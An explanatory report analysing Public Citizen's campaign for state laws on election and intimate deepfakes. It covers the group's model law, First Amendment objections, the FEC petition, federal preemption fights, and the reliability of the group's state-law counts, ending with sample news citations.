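Public Citizen wants every state to regulate both kinds of deepfake. In early 2025, it said it hoped that "all or nearly all" states would have such laws by the end of the year. That nearly happened for intimate deepfakes, which 46 states had addressed by January 2026. Only 31 states had addressed election deepfakes by November 2026.

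### The model election law

Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* applies to realistic but false images, audio and video created or manipulated with digital technology. The fake must depict a candidate or political party, with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. It must also either appear to a reasonable person to show something that never happened, or give a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original.

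Intent to deceive is enough under the model law, so the law can cover a fake that flatters a candidate. The description on the election tracker's page leaves out such fakes. A fake of a celebrity endorsing someone may still fall outside the law if no candidate or party appears in it.

The model law bars people and organizations from distributing such a deepfake within 90 days of an election if they know, or should have known, that it is a deepfake. Labeled deepfakes are exempt. The label must state that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". On a video, it must stay on screen throughout, in text that the average viewer can easily read. In an audio recording, it must be spoken at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes.

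A candidate shown in an unlabeled deepfake can ask a court for an injunction to stop its publication. The text doesn't provide for damages, and it gives parties no right to an injunction even though the definition covers them. The state's election agency can also seek a fine of up to $1,000, or up to $5,000 if the violator intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and up to $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years. These penalties are milder than Maryland's, which include prison.

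The model law lets broadcasters show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question. They are also exempt when they air a paid deepfake after a good-faith effort to check it, or when federal law requires them to run a candidate's ad. News websites and periodicals may publish a deepfake if they state clearly that it is inaccurate. Satire and parody need no label, but the model law doesn't define either term.

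Legislators who copy the model law will need to fix some of its drafting. The $10,000 fine depends on "prior convictions", although the law creates no crime. The definition covers fakes made with any digital technology, but the required label attributes them to AI. Someone who made a fake with ordinary photo-editing software could qualify for the exemption only by adding an inaccurate label.

The model law's text is also broader than Public Citizen's summary of it. In *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots*, a set of slides in the Alaska Legislature's files, Beller (2025) told legislators that such a law "only covers people who knowingly circulate a deepfake". But the text includes the words "should have known", which could also make a careless sharer liable. Beller also listed protection for platforms that make a reasonable effort to prevent deepfakes, but the model law has exceptions only for broadcasters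 and news publishers, not for social media platforms in general.

### The free-speech objection

Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argued that states should punish specific kinds of deception, whatever technology people use. They objected on practical grounds that AI is hard to define in a law. A narrow definition lets a deceiver switch to another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing.

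They object on constitutional grounds that a law against deceptive political speech restricts speech because of its content, so courts review it skeptically. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally protects even lies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, similarly wants any limit on expressive uses of AI to restrict as little expression as possible, according to Ballotpedia.

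In testimony on Maine's LD 517, Public Citizen (2025) called the bill "a transparency measure and not a restriction on the content of speech". The group's lobbyist Craig Holman pointed to the bill's exemptions for news and satire, and argued that nobody has a constitutional right to defraud voters. The model law has the same main features but meets only some of Gardner and Cleland's criteria.

| Gardner and Cleland's recommendation | Public Citizen's model law |
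|---|---|
| Target specific harms, such as lies about how to vote | Covers any realistic fake of a candidate or party meant to injure their reputation or deceive voters |
| Require knowing falsity and intent to deceive | Requires intent to injure or deceive, but covers distributors who "should have known" |
| Apply only shortly before voting | 90 days |
| Focus on campaigns, committees and paid consultants | Covers everyone |
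| Prefer disclosure to bans, with the same rules for all technologies | Requires disclosure, but only for digital fakes |
| Protect parody, satire and news | Exempts all three, with conditions for news |

The label exemption is a good answer to the charge that the model law bans speech, since people can publish any deepfake if they label it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the state forces speakers to add words to their message. A label can ruin a joke, and the satire exception protects a speaker only if a court agrees that the work is satire.

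Court rulings also cast doubt on whether Public Citizen's model law would survive a challenge. Hawaii's law exempted labeled media, and a judge still struck it down. Montana's disclosure law covers a shorter window than the model law and has similar wording on intent. A judge found in September 2026 that it probably violates the First Amendment. Neither ruling binds courts in other states, and Hawaii's penalties were much harsher than the model law's, but a state can't assume that exempting labeled media will save its law.

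Gardner and Cleland present Texas's law as a narrower alternative because it covers only videos, and only in the 30 days before an election. But they acknowledge that it hasn't faced a challenge like the one that defeated California's AB 2839, so its survival is weak evidence that a narrower law would withstand one.

Their account of the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire is more useful. In January 2024, thousands of voters heard an AI clone of the president's voice urging them not to vote in the primary. The state charged the consultant responsible under existing laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The defense had argued, among other things, that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The acquittal supports Public Citizen's view that older laws leave gaps. But the model law might not have covered the robocalls either,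 because it applies only to deepfakes of a candidate or party "on the state or local ballot".

### What Public Citizen wants on intimate deepfakes

Public Citizen also offers a model law on intimate deepfakes. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* describes these as videos or images "generated and/or circulated without a person's consent". That description covers both making and sharing an image, and includes adults and children.

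The bills Public Citizen has supported show which remedies it favors. In Texas, it backed HB 1121, which failed, because the bill would have added civil and criminal liability for producing, promoting or disclosing intimate deepfakes. The group also supported SB 441, now law, which concerns civil liability and extends to people who solicit such material.

Public Citizen took a similar position in Michigan, welcoming HB 5569 and HB 5570 in *Michigan Legislature Introduces Bill to Regulate Intimate A.I. Deepfakes*. The bills' sponsors wanted victims to be able to sue and distributors to face misdemeanor charges. Both bills failed, but the state later enacted another pair, HB 4047 and HB 4048.

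### The petition to the Federal Election Commission

Public Citizen has also sought federal rules on election deepfakes. Federal law prohibits candidates from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent. The group asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to issue a rule stating that the prohibition covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads unless the ad discloses it.

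The FEC's commissioners split 3–3 in June 2023 on whether to invite public comments. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny* reported that Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, thought the FEC lacked jurisdiction and that Public Citizen should go to Congress. Public Citizen petitioned again on July 13. This time the FEC invited comments and received more than 2,000.

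On September 19, 2024, the FEC declined to write the rule. It explained in its *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that the law is "technology neutral" and already applies to AI. It adopted an interpretive rule to that effect that day, by a vote of 5–1 according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) explains that an interpretive rule is guidance that doesn't bind the people the agency regulates.

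Public Citizen had already attacked the draft in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, in which its co-president Robert Weissman accused the FEC of preparing to "punt on a simple request". Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* that the decision provided "the sought-after clarity".

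Public Citizen therefore got the interpretation it wanted, but not a binding rule. Even a binding rule would have covered much less than the group's model state law. The federal prohibition on speaking for an opponent applies only to candidates and those working for them or under their control. A second prohibition bars anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party in order to raise money. Neither covers an influencer or independent group that posts a deepfake for other reasons.

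### Opposition to federal preemption

Public Citizen's other federal campaign is against preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The group doesn't oppose federal AI law in general. In testimony to a House committee, J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy for the group, called for a federal "floor of protection" that states could build on (Branch, 2025, *From Principles to Policy*).

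The dispute began in earnest in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. A group of 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed the ban in a letter to Congress. Beller endorsed the letter in Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

Two senators then proposed cutting the ban to five years and exempting some laws, including those that protect children. Branch replied in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

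A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defense bill, failed in December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded the bill wasn't the "best place" for it. President Trump warned states that month not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later they were increasingly doing so.

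In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), Branch called the draft "disastrous" and complained that it didn't address deepfake exploitation.

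That draft would probably not have affected most deepfake laws, because they regulate what people make or share, not how companies develop models. Its effect on Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is less clear. A Senate draft in September appeared broader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

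The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

### The figures in Public Citizen's advocacy

Public Citizen often issues a new total when a governor signs a law, and uses it to make a political point. When Maryland's governor signed one in May 2026, Public Citizen announced Maryland as the 30th state, urged the other 20 to follow and asked Congress not to preempt state laws. The release dates the signing "today" in its subheading and "yesterday" in its first sentence, so it's safer to take a law's date from the state legislature.

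Beller's Alaska slides, from early 2025, give totals of 21 states with laws on election deepfakes and "30 states" plus "1 more just passed" for intimate deepfakes. In February, Public Citizen (2025) gave Oregon legislators the same total for intimate deepfakes, 31. The election total includes Massachusetts, whose law was short-lived.

On May 12, Public Citizen (2025) told Maine legislators that 39 states had laws protecting "all people" from intimate deepfakes and that 35 had laws protecting adults. These can't both be right, since a law that protects all people protects adults. The 39 probably included four states that protected only minors, because Public Citizen's Oklahoma announcement that month mentioned four such states. If so, the "two-thirds of states" in that announcement may have been 35 states, rounded down.

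The most ambitious use of the totals came that May, in a statement for a Senate subcommittee hearing on deepfakes. Writing for the group, Branch listed state laws that preemption would put at risk. Public Citizen (2025) said that half of the states had passed election deepfake laws, which was accurate because "passed" includes Massachusetts. It also said that two-thirds of states had bans on deepfake pornography that gave victims the right to sue, which the Take It Down Act does not.

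Branch was right that the federal act gives victims no right to sue, but wrong to say it left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, since the act also creates criminal penalties. The claim about the states is unsupported. Public Citizen's intimate-image tracker has no column for remedies, and Williams said its 2024 total covered laws that either made sharing a crime or let victims sue. Many states do allow lawsuits, but confirming that two-thirds do would require checking each law.

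### Use by legislators

A document on a legislature's website isn't necessarily the legislature's own work. Public Citizen submitted the Alaska slides and the Maine and Oregon testimony, and the Senate Commerce Committee's website hosts one of the group's press releases. Branch's House testimony cites the election tracker in a footnote to support a statement that deepfake exploitation was already harming people, although the tracker lists bills and doesn't document harm.

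Clear examples of legislators citing the trackers in their own documents are hard to find. When the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) opposed preemption, it cited totals for all AI legislation, saying that 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 measures that year. The Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024) compares candidates' rights to sue in Arizona and Idaho, a comparison that could not have come from the tracker's table. Legislators can also turn to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

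Claims by state legislators in Public Citizen's publicity also need checking. In Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*, the Michigan representative Penelope Tsernoglou spoke of bans "across all 50 states" on non-consensual sexual content and on using AI to deceive voters. The release points readers to the two trackers, but neither has ever shown enacted laws in all 50 states. The claim would be closer to the truth if it referred to introduced bills.

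### Use by the press

Journalists have taken different totals from the same tracker. In September 2024, Williams reported that 21 states had intimate deepfake laws, counting only states whose laws protected adults. WFTV reported 28 at about the same time because it included states whose laws protected only minors. WFTV's figure is further evidence that Public Citizen undercounted when it announced 23 states at the launch.

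In the spring of 2025, Pluribus News' *Deepfake legislation gains momentum as lawmakers seek to curb AI misuse* cited Public Citizen's count of 23 states with election deepfake laws. It called New Jersey the 33rd state with an intimate deepfake law but gave no source for that number. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* also gave no source for its total of 28 states with political deepfake laws, so readers can't tell whose criteria it used.

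| Outlet | Date | Subject | States | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Press (Williams) | September 12, 2024 | Intimate | 21 | Laws protecting adults |
| WFTV | 2024 | Intimate | 28 | Laws protecting everyone or only minors |
| Pluribus News | About April 2025 | Election | 23 | Enacted laws, including Massachusetts's expired one |
| Biometric Update | 2025 | Election | 28 | Laws as of July 10, 2025, no source named |
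| Axios | August 2026 | Election | 29 | Laws in effect, according to the NCSL |

For the 2026 midterms, Axios and the Kansas Press Association used the NCSL's figures. The NCSL separated laws in effect from those that courts had blocked, which readers of Public Citizen's election tracker have to do themselves.

Errors in Public Citizen's data can also reach the press. In April 2026, Law360 corrected *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) after the group corrected its own figures. The story covered chatbot bills, not deepfakes, but the correction is a good reason to record the date of the tracker copy used for any figure.

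### A worked citation

A citation needs to name the tracker and its "Last updated" date, describe what the writer counted and say how the count treats laws that have expired or that courts have struck down. A news story could put it this way:

> By our count, 31 states had election deepfake laws as of November 9, 2026. We counted states with at least one bill marked "Enacted" in a tracker kept by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for such laws. We excluded Massachusetts, whose law has expired, and Hawaii, whose law a federal judge struck down. We included California and Montana, where courts have limited enforcement, and Pennsylvania, whose law may not be specific to elections.
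>
> Source: Public Citizen, "Tracker: State Legislation on Deepfakes in Elections," last updated November 9, 2026.

The words "our count" make clear that the total is the writer's, not Public Citizen's. For intimate deepfakes, the citation also has to state who the laws protect:

> As of October 20, 2025, 44 states had enacted laws against intimate deepfakes that protected both adults and minors, and two more had laws protecting only minors, according to our count of the bills in Public Citizen's tracker. We did not check whether each law was still in force.
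>
> Source: Public Citizen, "Tracker: State Legislation on Intimate Deepfakes," last updated October 20, 2025.
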